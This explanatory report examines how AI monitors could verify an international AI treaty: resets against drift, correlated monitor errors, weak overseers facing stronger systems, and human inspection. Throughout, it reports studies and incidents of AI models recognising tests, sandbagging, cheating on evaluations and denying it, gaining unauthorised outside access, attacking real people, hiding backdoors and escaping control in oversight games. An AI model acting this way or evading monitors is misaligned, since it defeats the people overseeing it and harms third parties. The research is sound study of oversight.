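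### How memory changes a model with fixed weights

Memory can change an agent's behaviour a great deal while its weights stay the same. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that worked for ten days to reproduce a published research result. Its weights stayed fixed, but its early notes changed what it did later.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) measured how self-revision affects safety. They let AI assistants revise their own instruction files, memory procedures or tools while doing ordinary office and household tasks, then stopped the revisions and tested the assistants on new tasks. Identical assistants that could not revise themselves took the same tests. In the selected runs, the self-revising assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the fixed ones failed none. The self-revising assistants also completed more of the test tasks (47%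 against 36%), so a developer who looked only at usefulness would have considered the changes an improvement.

The contrast of 316 to zero exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for cases in which only the self-revising assistant failed. Across all 3,435 tests in that search, the self-revising assistants failed 32% and the fixed ones 24%. The difference is still clear, but a fixed assistant can also fail often.

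Tools were the most dangerous thing to revise, with failures in 56% of the selected tests. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only if the user asked, when the safe default was to always remove them. A later task could then leak those details even if the assistant's reasoning looked harmless. Resetting a treaty monitor must therefore cover its tools as well as its notes.

Memory can also cause a sudden change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusals of harmful requests fell by 45% after it had accumulated experience, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers suggest that particular incidents can trigger such changes, unlike the gradual decay they saw with further training. Clearing memory seems to help. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe behaviour dropped substantially when researchers tested the same models without their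 accumulated memories.

### The reset procedure

For a treaty monitor, a full reset might work like this:

1. Each government keeps its copy of the approved version, including any tools, on storage that the monitor cannot write to.
2. Before each start, the machine computes a hash of everything it has loaded, and both governments compare it with the hash of the current version.
3. The monitor answers a few test cases with known answers, then examines one real case.
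4. It answers more test cases before the session ends. If it now gets them wrong, the operators set aside its verdict and give the case to a fresh copy.
5. A separate program records the verdict, the version, the time and a hash of the evidence in a log that the monitor can neither read nor alter.
6. The operators end the session, cut the power to clear the working memory, and load the stored version again.

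In step 2, the governments have to check that the monitor is the current version, because older versions also had approved hashes. Otherwise, a host could reload last year's monitor after people had learned how to fool it.

The test cases matter because a reset erases both the drift and the evidence of it. Without them, a monitor could go wrong late in every session and still appear to work perfectly after each reset. The operators could save the whole session for later study, but the saved copy would contain the prover's secrets and would have to stay in the prover's sealed room.

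Shumailov and colleagues list resetting after each computation as one way to keep a TCME stateless. They also assume that monitoring tools can stop the model if somebody interferes with it. For a treaty, resetting after each case also has an advantage over resetting on a schedule, because if the monitor restarted every midnight, a prover could send its most suspicious files late in the evening, when the context was fullest.

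A reset between cases does not prevent drift within a case that involves millions of tokens of code. The operators could split the case among several short sessions. According to *Stateless Language Agents*, researchers who ran coding agents for up to 100 million tokens found that several shorter sessions could outperform one long session with the same total budget. But a violation may be visible only when the monitor compares two distant parts of the code, and no single short session would contain both.

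### Illustration: 1,000 hours with and without a reset

Suppose that a monitor has a 0.1% chance of drifting in each hour of work and never recovers by itself. The chance that it has drifted by hour $t$ is

$$P(t) = 1 - (1 - 0.001)^t.$$

After 1,000 hours without a reset, the chance that the monitor is in a drifted state is 63%. If the operators reset it every 24 hours, that chance peaks at about 2.4% just before each reset.

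Resets shorten the time the monitor spends drifted. Without them, it would spend an average of about 370 of its 1,000 working hours drifted. With daily resets, it would spend about 12. The chance that it drifts at least once during those 1,000 hours is still 63%. A country that needed only one wrong verdict might still get it, but it could no longer rely on the monitor staying wrong for weeks.

The calculation assumes that the hourly risk is constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, made the same assumption about a different kind of failure. He found that the success rates of AI agents on software and research tasks fell with task length roughly as if the agents had a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The half-life of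 the monitor in the illustration would be about 693 hours.

Ord changed his mind in 2026, when further analyses suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these analyses cannot settle the question. Suppose every task has a constant risk but some tasks are riskier than others. The risky ones mostly fail early, so the tasks that last longest are mainly the safe ones, and the average risk appears to fall. Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to look for the true pattern. For five leading models, one dataset suggests that the risk rises during a task, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. In a second dataset, the answer depends on how the researchers estimated the human times.

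The value of resets depends heavily on whether the risk of drift rises, stays constant or falls during a session. The table compares monitors with these three patterns, each of which would have a 63% chance of drifting in 1,000 uninterrupted hours. The chance of drift by hour $t$ is $1 - e^{-(t/1000)^k}$, with $k = 2$ for the rising risk, 1 for the constant risk and ½ for the falling risk.

| Risk during a session | Chance of drift by hour 24 | Time spent drifted, no resets | Time spent drifted, daily resets |
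|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.06% | 25% | 0.02% |
| Constant | 2.4% | 37% | 1.2% |
| Falling | 14% | 47% | 10% |

Resets almost eliminate the problem if the risk of drift rises during a session. If the risk falls, each reset returns the monitor to its riskiest hours, and the monitor still spends a tenth of its time in a drifted state. The parties could find out which pattern applies by giving the monitor the same test cases at several points in many long sessions. Nobody has published such measurements for a treaty monitor, and the 0.1% figure is only an example.

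### Identical monitors make identical mistakes

A reset restores every ordinary weakness of the saved state, along with any planted flaw. If the approved version misses a certain way of disguising a training run, it will still miss it after every reset, so a country that has succeeded once can use the same method indefinitely.

Suppose that a monitor misses 20% of violations and the parties run five checks on each case. If the checks err independently, the chance that all five miss a given violation is

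$$0.2^5 = 0.00032,$$

or about 0.03%. If the checks are five identical copies that give the same answer to the same file, all five miss together with a probability of 20%. The extra copies would guard against a broken machine but not against a blind spot in the model.

Five different models catch fewer violations than five independent ones would, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how one statement relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges, and groups of five averaged about the same. If five different monitors each miss 20% of violations, then, as a rough estimate, all five will miss the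 same violation 4% of the time ($0.2^2$). That is much better than 20%, but more than a hundred times the 0.03% expected if their errors were independent.

Other studies found an effect in the same direction but of a different size. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were equivalent to about three and a half independent judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

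The last finding is a problem for a treaty because if China and the United States each built an excellent monitor, the two might miss many of the same violations even without sharing any code. A simple program that adds up chip-hours, or a human reviewer, might provide a more independent check than another language model. Kohli also found that the majority vote of all nine models was no better than the best single model, and that clever ways of weighting the votes barely helped.

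### Patterns that outlast a session

A monitor that keeps no information between cases could not link three small undeclared training runs that build on one another, so it would clear them all. It would also miss a laboratory that moved slightly more of its chips to secret work every month.

Checking every action against fixed rules does not reveal such trends. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulated AI agents whose behaviour gradually moved away from its starting point, in three scenarios of 1,000 steps each. The rule checker flagged none of the 3,000 steps, although the measured deviation kept growing. A detector that regularly updated its baseline for normal behaviour also did poorly in two of the scenarios, because the baseline came to include the changed behaviour. A measure that always compared the agents with their original behaviour kept registering the change.

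This favours a frozen monitor, as long as something else keeps the history. The log from the reset procedure could hold a few agreed facts about each run, such as its size, its dates and the hashes of its first and last weights. A short program with no AI could then link runs whose hashes match and add up their operations, and both governments could read all of its code.

Some patterns are too vague for an ordinary program to detect, so the monitor would have to see part of the history, which gives it a memory again. Menon and colleagues' results suggest limiting that history to numbers and fixed categories and leaving out the monitor's earlier reasoning. A bad habit or a planted instruction would then be much less likely to pass from one session to the next. Some risk would remain, because the monitor could learn to repeat "no violation" from a column with 500 such entries, so the parties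 might leave out past verdicts as well.

### Ageing and approved updates

An unchanged monitor can become less effective as AI training methods change. Suppose that a monitor catches 95% of violations that use training methods it knows and 50% of those that use new ones, and that new methods replace a fifth of the remaining known ones each year. Its overall detection rate would fall to 86% after one year and 73% after three, even though its hash stayed the same. The parties would therefore have to repeat their tests with current methods even if nobody had altered the monitor, and they would eventually have to update it.

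Updating the monitor brings back part of the problem that freezing it was meant to solve. The parties can examine each new version before it enters service, but every update is another chance to plant a flaw or start a political dispute. Frequent updates would also use up test cases. If ruling out a miss rate of 1% takes 299 fresh staged violations, monthly updates would need almost 3,600 a year.

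Even small changes can cause failures. In Das and colleagues' study, editing only the assistants' instruction files, with the weights unchanged, led to failures in 39% of the selected tests. A treaty should therefore require full approval for changes to the monitor's instructions. Changes to an ordinary list, such as the hashes of permitted models, could follow a quicker procedure.

Small updates can also add up to a large change. If each new version may differ from the previous one on at most 1% of a fixed set of cases, twenty updates could change the verdict on up to 20% of them without any single update looking alarming. To prevent this, the parties could compare every version with the original as well as with its predecessor, and explain each difference. They would have to accept some differences, since one purpose of an update is to correct the original's mistakes.

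The obvious rule for approval is to require every party's agreement. This prevents one government from installing a monitor that favours it, but it also lets a government that has found a blind spot veto the repair. Majority voting would avoid the veto in a treaty with many parties, though a great power would be unlikely to let other states decide what software reads its secrets. With two parties, majority voting is the same as unanimity. The approval of NET-VISA under the nuclear test ban is a modest precedent, but it was slow even though the software only proposes events for analysts to check.

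An expiry date might weaken the incentive to veto repairs. Each version of the monitor could lapse after, say, two years unless the parties reapproved it or agreed on a replacement. The treaty would have to specify what happens if they do neither. If monitoring stopped, a state that wanted to cheat could wait for the date to pass. Human inspectors could take over instead, so that blocking a replacement would bring that state under closer scrutiny.

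Urgent repairs need a separate rule. Suppose an engineer discovers a phrase that makes the monitor clear any file containing it. A full update might take months, during which every party would know how to cheat. The parties could agree in advance that any party may suspend the monitor immediately and send its cases to human reviewers. They could also add a simple filter that removes the phrase before the model reads the file, since a filter is far easier to examine than new weights.

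When a new version is ready, the operators should install it in a fresh session. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in their agents' instructions after 15 steps but kept the earlier conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old goal.

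## Weaker monitors facing stronger AI systems

Every update to a treaty monitor uses up test cases and negotiating time, so the version in service will often be years behind the AI systems whose work it judges. The parties also have reasons to keep the monitor small, since a small model is easier to examine and can infer less from the secrets it reads. A laboratory that wanted to evade the monitor could use its own best model to write the code, the logs and the declaration. How much this gap in ability matters depends on what the monitor has to check.

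### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error. Checking that 83 and 97 are an answer takes one multiplication, and a pocket calculator can do it however clever the person who found them. More generally, let $x$ be a case, $w$ the evidence that the prover submits with it, and $V$ a fixed test that accepts or rejects the pair. A weak monitor can safely judge a much stronger prover if:

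- for every honest case, the prover can find some $w$ that $V$ accepts
- for every dishonest case, $V$ rejects every possible $w$

The second condition matters most. When it holds, no convincing false evidence exists, so extra intelligence doesn't help a cheater.

Rerunning a recorded workload comes close to this standard. A rerun takes as many operations as the original, but the monitor doesn't need to understand the workload. It only checks whether the numbers match, whatever system produced them.

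A research plan is very different. Suppose a laboratory proposes to study how the order of training data affects what a model learns. The results might explain why models go wrong, or they might help train a more powerful model on the same chips, and the experiments could be identical in both cases. No test of the document can satisfy the second condition, because a dishonest team can submit exactly the plan an honest team would have written. The monitor has to infer the purpose from the context, and a stronger model is better at making that context look innocent.

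Code falls somewhere in between. If somebody points out a line that sends data to an undeclared server, even a weak monitor can confirm it. But to establish that a program has no hidden function, the monitor must consider everything the program might do.

### Four games with a measured gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances fall as its opponent gets stronger. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. As a measure of general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. These are Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have. Each model also received separate ratings for its skill as an overseer, $E_G$, and as an opponent, $E_H$, in each game. The overseer's chance of winning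 is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer wins half its games against an equally rated opponent, and about one in eleven if it is rated 400 points lower on the game's own scale. The table shows the estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out in discussion which player is the secret killer | 13.5% |
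| Debate | Decide which of two debaters has the right answer | 51.7% (guessing gives about 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues derived these figures from lines fitted to the game results. The figures also assume that the overseer can use intermediate models when that improves its chances, so they are not simply the scores of weak models against strong ones.

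Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to a treaty inspection, and the one in which extra ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. The details are less alarming than the 10% estimate. More capable models wrote working flaws more often but weren't better at concealing them. Even the strongest opponents won only about half their games against the weakest overseers, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. However, the flaws were simple, and a person could often spot them, whereas a real laboratory could spread a concealed function over many files. The opponents were also all playing a role the researchers had assigned, and a model trained to deceive might do better.

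Before these games, Engels and colleagues tried a simpler one, Counting-to-21. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11 and 16. More capable models did better only until they found the best strategy, after which further ability made no difference. A program of a few lines that moves first will beat any opponent, including one far more intelligent than the program's author. Ideally, treaty negotiators would give a weak monitor tasks like this, where it can reach the point beyond which more ability doesn't help.

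### Critics, instructions and time to think

Later experiments suggest that debate can help a weak judge do better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger model's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. The widest gap was between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%.

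In one version, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. In another, a critic of the same strength could agree or object. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs, including the one with the widest gap, mostly because the judge stopped approving wrong answers. It made no measurable difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. A single critique helped almost as much as a full debate.

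A treaty could use the same division of labour. The verifier would bring its best model into the sealed room as a critic, and the small, jointly examined monitor would rule on each objection. This division makes sense because confirming a violation is easier than finding one. But the prover would have to let a rival's strongest model read its code, so the critic would need the same strict limits on output as the monitor. Elasky and colleagues also used only problems with definite answers and leave open whether a critic would help with vaguer ones, so it may not help the monitor judge the purpose of a research plan.

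Sometimes a monitor fails for reasons other than lack of ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models on a monitoring task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. The models averaged about 61%, not far above guessing. The study found no sign that more capable models did better, but with only nine models it could have detected only a large effect. When seven of the models received a procedure to follow, their average rose from 59% to 84%.

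Monitors may also do better when they reason for longer. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five models that supervised AI agents and could intervene at checkpoints. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with published weights, effectively tied for first place with Gemini 3.8 Flash. These two also reasoned the longest, writing roughly six to nine times as much at each checkpoint as GPT-6.1 Sol, which did worse. This is useful for a treaty because the parties can give a frozen monitor better instructions and more time without changing its weights. However, the study concerned agents that failed at their tasks, and a state that deliberately hides a violation is harder to catch.

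### Strong models recognise tests

An agreement might require inspectors to test every new model before its developer deploys it, perhaps to confirm that it lacks a banned ability. The results are informative only if the model behaves similarly when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, puts that assumption in doubt.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's account of it, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

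A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, which counted a transcript only if the model's internal activity linked the suspicion to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even whether it makes the behaviour better or worse. A treaty needs evaluation invariance, meaning that the model acts the same whether or not it suspects a test. A model with this property could be safely judged by its test results even if it recognised every test.

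A worst case shows what is at stake. Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks, recognises 96% of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. It will then break the rule in only

$$0.04 \times 0.05 = 0.002$$

of tests, or 0.2%. Without test recognition, 59 tests would give inspectors a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. With it, they would need about 1,500, and a series of 300 tests would come out perfectly clean more than half the time. The inspectors would have no way of knowing this from the results.

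Tests for a banned ability have a more direct weakness, because a model can do badly on purpose. OpenAI found examples of GPT-6 Astra doing this, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Questioning a model afterwards isn't reliable either. All five models in a set of AISI cybersecurity tests cheated, and they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when asked, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI warned that such cheating is especially dangerous in fields where success is hard to verify.

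A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe the situation isn't real. Under a treaty, this rule would stop a government from excusing a failed test by arguing that its model had recognised the test.

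More realistic tests help somewhat, and AISI has built a tool that imitates real-world use of a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but can no longer be the main safeguard. It favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and repeatedly renewing their authorisation. For a treaty, this would mean continuous access to working systems, which is a much larger concession than a single inspection.

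The problem is another reason for the parties to keep their own monitor simple. A narrow program that classifies chip logs probably cannot distinguish a test from real use. If the parties chose a powerful general model instead, they would have to consider whether it had behaved well in their joint trials only because it recognised them as tests.

### How far to trust developers' own monitoring

A verifier that cannot rely on tests might use the developer's records instead, since the developer monitors its own models all the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined how well this works at Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic had reported a low risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,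 Hua and Barnes, 2026) concludes, as a best guess, that this assessment was correct.

But they credited the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to Anthropic's training or safeguards, and that reason will weaken as the models improve. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than the published evidence had, and a foreign government would usually see only the published evidence.

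Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. METR had far more access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

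Even a well-resourced developer can miss incidents by leaving records out of a search. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed that Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which the company found only after gathering material to share with METR. A more capable monitor reading the same files would also have missed it. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

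Anthropic had full access and was trying to find the incidents, whereas a treaty verifier would have less access and the prover might be trying to hide them. Developers' monitoring is also becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let outsiders see what a model is doing are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A developer's logs could still give inspectors useful leads, but a log that shows no violations would be weak evidence of compliance.

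### Keeping to evidence that needs no judgement

One way to protect a weak monitor is to give it only questions whose answers a stronger system cannot change by argument. It would compare hashes, add up operations, read power meters and check reruns.

*FormalJudge* (2026) offers some support for this approach. Researchers paired judges and agents of four sizes, from 7 billion to 72 billion weights, and measured how well the judges detected deception. Ordinary model judges became much less accurate as the agents grew, and letting them reason at length did not reliably help. In the alternative method, the model only extracts individual facts, and a logic program checks whether they break the rules. A judge with 7 billion weights using this method was highly accurate against agents ten times its size, and accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size. The model can still extract a false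 fact if the prover has planted one, so a treaty would have to tie the facts to committed records.

A weaker monitor requires a cruder agreement. If the monitor cannot determine the purpose of work, the parties cannot usefully prohibit work on that basis. They can limit chips, operations or the models on an approved list, but these limits will block some harmless projects and miss dangerous research that needs few chips.

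### Calling on people

The monitor could instead pass difficult cases to human reviewers. AISI used both people and an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests, but it describes its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

If people had spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic, they would have needed about 153,000 hours, or 85 people working for a year, and they would have read many secrets. A treaty monitor would therefore have to refer only a small fraction of its cases to human reviewers, and choosing those cases takes some of the ability that the monitor lacks. Skilful violations look ordinary, so the violations it refers would be the clumsy ones. The reviewers may also struggle to understand code that a far more capable system wrote.

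### Approving stronger monitors in steps

The parties could also upgrade the monitor in small steps. The current version would help examine a slightly stronger candidate, which would help examine the next one once approved. Keeping the monitor fixed has a drawback, since *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to exploit a fixed judge faster when the judge is weaker.

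Engels and colleagues worked out when such a ladder helps. In their simplest case, ability is worth the same to both sides. Let $D$ be the total gap in ability, $n$ the number of equal steps, and $a$ the overseer's advantage against an opponent of equal ability, all on the Elo scale. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is

$$P = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D/n - a)/400}}\right)^n.$$

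For a gap of 1,200 points, this gives:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | Success in one step | Success with the best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% (one step) |
| 400 points | 1% | 19% (six steps) |
| 800 points | 9% | 83% (seven steps) |

Adding steps helps a lot when the task favours the overseer and not at all when it doesn't. Making the task easier to check may therefore achieve more than adding another step. The formula also treats the steps as independent, but in practice a flawed monitor, once approved, would help to approve its successors.

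Small risks add up over the life of a treaty. If each approval had a 5% chance of admitting a bad monitor, the chance of having admitted at least one would pass 50% with the fourteenth approval. With a new version every two years, that would take less than three decades.

Each upgrade also makes the monitor less acceptable. A stronger version can infer more from the prover's secrets, is harder to examine and is more likely to recognise the parties' approval tests. If the parties kept upgrading the monitor until it matched the systems it judged, it would be about as capable as Goertzel's AI Nanny, although without control of the robots. They might do better to decide in advance how capable the monitor may become and use other forms of verification for questions beyond that level.

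## Human inspectors and treaty-obeying AI agents as alternatives

Some questions will be too hard for a monitor that is simple enough for rival governments to examine. The parties could send human inspectors to answer these questions. They could also try to prevent violations by designing governments' AI agents to refuse any order that would break a treaty.

### A draft agreement built around inspectors

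The most detailed plan for human inspection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty of fifteen articles to prevent this for as long as necessary, possibly decades. The United States and China would lead it, and other states would join later. Its main limits are:

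- a ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ operations
- a ban on further training of existing models above $10^{23}$ operations
- compulsory approval and monitoring of any run above $10^{22}$ operations
- a ban on keeping clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside declared, monitored sites

The first ban begins at a hundredth of the threshold above which the hypothetical agreement requires training runs to be declared. It would have outlawed DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train.

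Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on clusters leaves hobbyists alone. It also fits the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform roughly $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, so $N$ of them complete $F$ operations in about

$$t = \frac{F}{10^{15} N}$$

seconds. With 16 chips, that is a week for $10^{22}$ operations and two years for $10^{24}$. The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range but would find the banned range impractical.

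Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years, a training run of $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what had previously required more than 200 times as many. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods and AI chips.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, keep a list of permitted training techniques and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

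Before a training run in the monitored range, the developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only listed techniques. They could not take any data away. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause. Either country could abuse its power to approve runs by blocking a rival's harmless commercial model.

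The inspectors would use cameras, power and network measurements, declared workloads and reruns to check how the chips are used, much as in other schemes for data centres. If they could not verify a chip's use, its owner would have to switch it off. To check compliance with the research ban, they would interview scientists, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors from both countries inside high-risk organisations.

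Inspections of suspected secret sites look much weaker. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year, but each inspection needs the council's consensus. While the council has only two members, either can veto an inspection of its own territory. A large hidden cluster could also finish its run before inspectors arrived. If the chips ran as efficiently as in the formula, 20,000 H100s would need about 14 hours to reach $10^{24}$ operations. A cluster of 1,000 would need about twelve days, so inspectors could arrive in the middle of the run.

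The draft allows sensitive sites, such as military data centres, to have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks. A limited AI monitor would fit the plan most naturally at these sites.

No government has accepted anything close to these limits. MIRI's *Summary* suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by advance notice of major training runs and joint tests of verification methods. The first two steps would need very little inspection.

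### Inspectors with a security chief's view

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes accepting the loss of secrecy in order to verify a slowdown. Opponents of a slowdown often argue that no country will accept verification unless it protects secrets, and that the technology to do this is years away. Under the paper's proposal, called whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around laboratories and data centres, question staff, and read code, internal messages, work logs and records of chip use. They would see what a company's chief information security officer sees but could not change anything.

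According to the essay, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so giving inspectors this view might be as simple as granting them read-only permissions. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what each was for. They could also enforce rules that a narrow monitor would struggle to enforce, such as limits on how long AI agents may work unsupervised or which skills a company may train into its models. An inspector who can read the team's messages and talk to its members has a much better chance of learning an experiment's purpose than a program with access only to the code.

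Inspectors would have far too much material to read themselves, so AI Frontiers suggests that they direct the inspected company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search it for possible violations. The company's agents are a poor choice because that company controls them. Using outside agents would be a form of AI-assisted inspection, and the parties would have to agree on which AI to trust.

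The essay answers the objection about secrets by arguing that the companies can't keep them anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal message boards. Foreign governments can bribe or threaten staff, break into networks and plant spyware in hardware before it arrives. If one country raced ahead, its rival would soon catch up by using methods stolen from it.

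In the terms of the inequality that began this comparison of openness and security, the claim is that a rival already sees a good deal. If $t_0$ is what its spies learn without an agreement, the prover loses only the difference, and a deal is possible when

$$c(t_{\min}) - c(t_0) < B.$$

This is a fair correction to the usual argument, but it doesn't show that the difference is small. A spy gets fragments, may misunderstand them and can be caught, while an inspector would legally get the whole archive and have staff to explain it. Companies can also improve their security, which would lower $t_0$, whereas whole-lab inspection would lock in their exposure by treaty. The argument also applies better to commercial methods than to military work, which governments guard more closely.

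### What states have accepted before

American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, according to AI Frontiers. Other agreements also show that rivals often inspect each other. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted the 99 verification mechanisms in Uppsala University's dataset by who did the inspecting. The mechanisms come from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. The parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements. In multilateral agreements, bodies created by the treaty inspected under 26% of mechanisms and existing outside bodies under 21%.

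The same data are less encouraging about how much access rivals allow each other. Parties inspecting each other mostly had close access to particular items, while institutions more often had access to whole areas. Inspecting a whole lab would give a rival the broad access that states have more readily given to institutions.

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They watched every truck that left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could weigh large vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the factory. An equivalent inspector at an AI company would stay outside and measure its electricity use and network traffic.

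Institutions also run 9 of the 13 mechanisms that allow challenge inspections, which investigate suspected cheating, although they run only about a fifth of all mechanisms. A right to challenge therefore appears in roughly 43% of the institutions' mechanisms and 5% of those in which parties inspect each other. States tend not to use this right against a violator with a powerful ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose letting unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation, and a limited AI monitor could detect those patterns.

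Both studies came out of a two-day research event. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight of laboratories and build an international inspectorate over time, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges won't be enough. The data also cover only agreements that states signed, so they cannot show what states refused.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

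Inspectors and monitors look for violations, whereas *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes preventing some violations. As governments hand more of their work to AI agents, they could design the agents to carry out all orders except those that would breach a named treaty. The refusal would happen inside the state's own system, so foreign inspectors might not need to watch what the agents do.

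The article's main concern is AI agents that serve their government without regard for the law. A soldier or official may refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or fear prosecution, but such an agent would do none of these. In experiments the article cites, machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. Lawless agents might also break a treaty on their own initiative to help their government, which could then deny having ordered the violation.

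Developers could teach an agent the treaty through its training data, or give it the text to consult while it works. Suppose that an agent manages the chips of a government laboratory. It receives an order to start the third of three linked, undeclared training runs that only together exceed the declaration threshold. Under the procedure in the article, it would:

1. notice that the order may conflict with the duty to declare large runs
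2. find the relevant clause and list its plausible meanings, such as counting each run separately or adding linked runs together
3. consult other rules of international law or a tribunal's rulings if the text leaves doubt
4. estimate how likely the order is to be a breach
5. refuse if that likelihood exceeds the legal risk that the treaty allows, and perhaps suggest declaring the runs first

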